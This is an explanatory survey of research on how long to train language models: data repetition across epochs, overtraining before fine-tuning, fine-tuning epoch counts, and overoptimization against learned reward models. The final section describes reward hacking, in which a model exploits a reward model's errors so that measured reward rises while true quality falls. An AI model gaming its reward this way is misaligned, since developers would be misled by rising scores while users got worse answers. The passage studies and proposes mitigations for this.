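Chai and Xiong (2026) explain in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* why studies have recommended different numbers of epochs. They trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave every model 2.5 tokens of unique text per weight, the best number on web text stayed close to 4 at all sizes. A developer who moves to a larger model should therefore reduce the number of epochs unless the amount of text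 grows too.

They also measured how much worse a model does with repeated text than with the same amount of fresh text. In bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts held-out text, the extra loss is about

0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × weights / U

For a model with 300 million weights, four epochs add about 0.003 bits per byte when the dataset has 5 billion tokens and about 0.038, roughly twelve times as much, when it has half a billion. The formula comes from models with 23 to 361 million weights, not counting the weights that represent the vocabulary, so applying it to a model with hundreds of billions would be a guess.

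Hold-out stopping is hard to apply to these runs for the same reason as in ordinary pretraining. Chai and Xiong gave each number of epochs its own run with a complete learning-rate schedule, because comparing checkpoints saved partway through a longer run can give the wrong ranking. A developer comparing four epochs with eight therefore has to complete both runs, and loses the compute saving that makes early stopping attractive in smaller networks.

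The gap between training loss and held-out loss is also a poor warning sign. Chai and Xiong found that having a model read each block of text several times in a row, rather than spacing the repetitions out, raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte but nearly closed the gap.

Their models trained without weight decay or dropout, either of which can make repetition less harmful. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, provide evidence for this. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), such models barely got worse when the number of unique tokens fell from 96 billion to half a billion. Ten epochs over 10 billion tokens also did only mild harm to ordinary models, less than expected.

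*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion models' tolerance of repeated text to the random removal of input tokens. With dropout and weight decay, ordinary models used repeated text at least as efficiently as diffusion models. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trained one model on both tasks and reports no decline under heavy repetition. A developer with little text can regularize the model and keep training, although each epoch still takes as much computation as the last.

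### Overtraining before fine-tuning

Pretraining can go on too long for later fine-tuning, even while it keeps improving the model. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller set of examples such as instructions with good answers. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one.

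Springer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a language model saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the later copies performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse on a test of following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and 2 percent worse on a set of school science questions. It scored about the same as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Pretraining validation loss cannot reveal it, because that loss was still falling.

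They argue that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change. They pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. Eventually this increase outweighed the gain from further pretraining, so the loss with noise added first fell and then rose as pretraining continued.

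They also proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network that learns directions in the data one at a time, strongest first. Suppose the weight matrices have d rows and columns, and the noise has variance γ². Learning a direction of strength s lowers the loss by s², but the noise adds at least 2dγ²s, so learning it raises the disturbed model's loss when s is below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, the threshold is 0.2. Learning a direction of strength 0.5 helps, while learning one of strength 0.1 raises the loss by at least 0.01.

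Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many weights, when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, while the smaller model began to decline at more than 2,000, so the two results are compatible. These results don't show whether the larger model would decline with longer training.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining could make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, but made small image models more stable.

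In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) also found that fine-tuning made models forget more when it started from later pretraining checkpoints, but they dispute the cause. They attribute the increase mainly to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. As the learning rate falls, the model settles on weights where small changes alter its predictions more. In SmolLM3, forgetting rose suddenly when the learning rate began to fall. If they are right, a developer could keep the long pretraining run and change its final phase.

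Rofin and colleagues say that their evidence for this link is partly correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models are also evidence that the learning rate is not the whole explanation. Each completed a learning rate schedule that ended at zero, but those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment but changed gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction loss, which reduced the harm from overtraining. Mixing some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also reduced it. Stopping pretraining early is therefore only one remedy, and it gives up the improvement in the base model from further pretraining.

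### How long to fine-tune

Fine-tuning on small data sets usually takes several epochs. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) collected epoch counts from reports on models that learn from worked solutions. Olmo 3 used 2 epochs over more than 2 million examples, and DeepSeek-R1 used 2 to 3. s1 and LIMO, which had small, carefully chosen data sets, used 5 and 15 epochs respectively.

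These numbers produced models good enough to release, but they may not have been the best choices, because the reports mostly list them as details of a recipe and do not compare them with alternatives.

Kopiczko and colleagues ran such a comparison by fine-tuning three models on long worked solutions. Every run used 51,200 weight updates, so runs with more epochs used fewer different examples. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

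| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Every model performed far better after eight epochs than after one. With further training, Olmo3-7B hardly changed, but by 128 epochs the smallest model had lost more than half of its best accuracy.

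As Olmo3-7B trained for more epochs, its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, even though its accuracy on the test problems improved. Ordinary early stopping based on that loss would have favored runs that were much too short. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest monitoring the training data instead and stopping once the model predicts nearly every training token correctly. This is slightly late for Qwen3-4B, whose test accuracy peaked when it predicted 96 percent of the training tokens correctly and was lower at 99.9 percent.

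Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers within the length limit, since an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished only 24 percent of its answers after one epoch and about 89 percent after 32. Repetition may therefore have taught the model when to stop writing more than it taught it new mathematics.

The experiment also does not justify throwing examples away, because it held the number of updates fixed and so did not test 16 epochs over all 51,200 examples. Results on mathematics solutions written by other models suggest that the effect of more updates depends on the quality of the data. Raising the number of updates from 6,400 to 25,600 increased the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt from 55.0 to 66.6 percent when a strong model had written the solutions, but lowered it from 54.0 to 49.5 percent when a weak model had.

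Fine-tuning can also make a model lose general abilities. Kopiczko and colleagues measured this with a broad knowledge test. Every fine-tuned version of Olmo3-7B lost some accuracy, but training repeatedly on 200 examples lowered accuracy less than the same number of updates on a larger set.

Rofin and colleagues found that the learning rate has a large effect on how much general ability a model loses during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion weights, until they overfitted, and scores on six tests of general ability always fell. At the same training loss, models with a higher learning rate had lost more ability, so the number of epochs alone does not determine how much is lost. They recommend the smallest learning rate that does not hurt performance on the target task, but they did not measure how well the models followed new instructions.

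### Training against a learned reward

After fine-tuning a language model, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model only approximates what people want, so the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. The measured reward then keeps rising while the answers get worse.

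In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes as a language model trains against a learned reward model. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a large reward model in place of people to define the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained the language model to maximize the smaller models' scores.

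The researchers tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model to the current one. In the simplest method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favorite. The gain in true reward then follows

gain = d (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve with log d in place of the last d.

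With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1. Best-of-n sampling reaches that distance with about 148 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a higher measured reward, but the true gain falls to 0.75, and at d = 4 it is zero.

A common safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the divergence. In experiments by Gao and his co-authors, the penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance. It acted like early stopping, making the model settle sooner on the same curve, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true reward. A developer therefore cannot reuse one reward model's distance limit for another, and needs new human judgments to find the peak.

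Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), they reported that quality often began to fall before the first epoch was complete, so a rule that checks only once per epoch would often miss the best model.

Distance limits can also fail in principle. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high measured reward while staying very close to its starting point and gaining no true reward. The reward models they examined did not seem to have such errors.

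In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true reward. The rule requires a known limit on how much the measured reward can differ from the true one, and it may stop so early that it gives up much of the possible gain.

Better reward models can make early stopping less necessary. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and scored each answer cautiously, for example by taking the lowest score any of the models gave it. Combined with a small penalty on distance from the starting policy, this prevented overoptimization in their reinforcement learning experiments without lowering the true reward.
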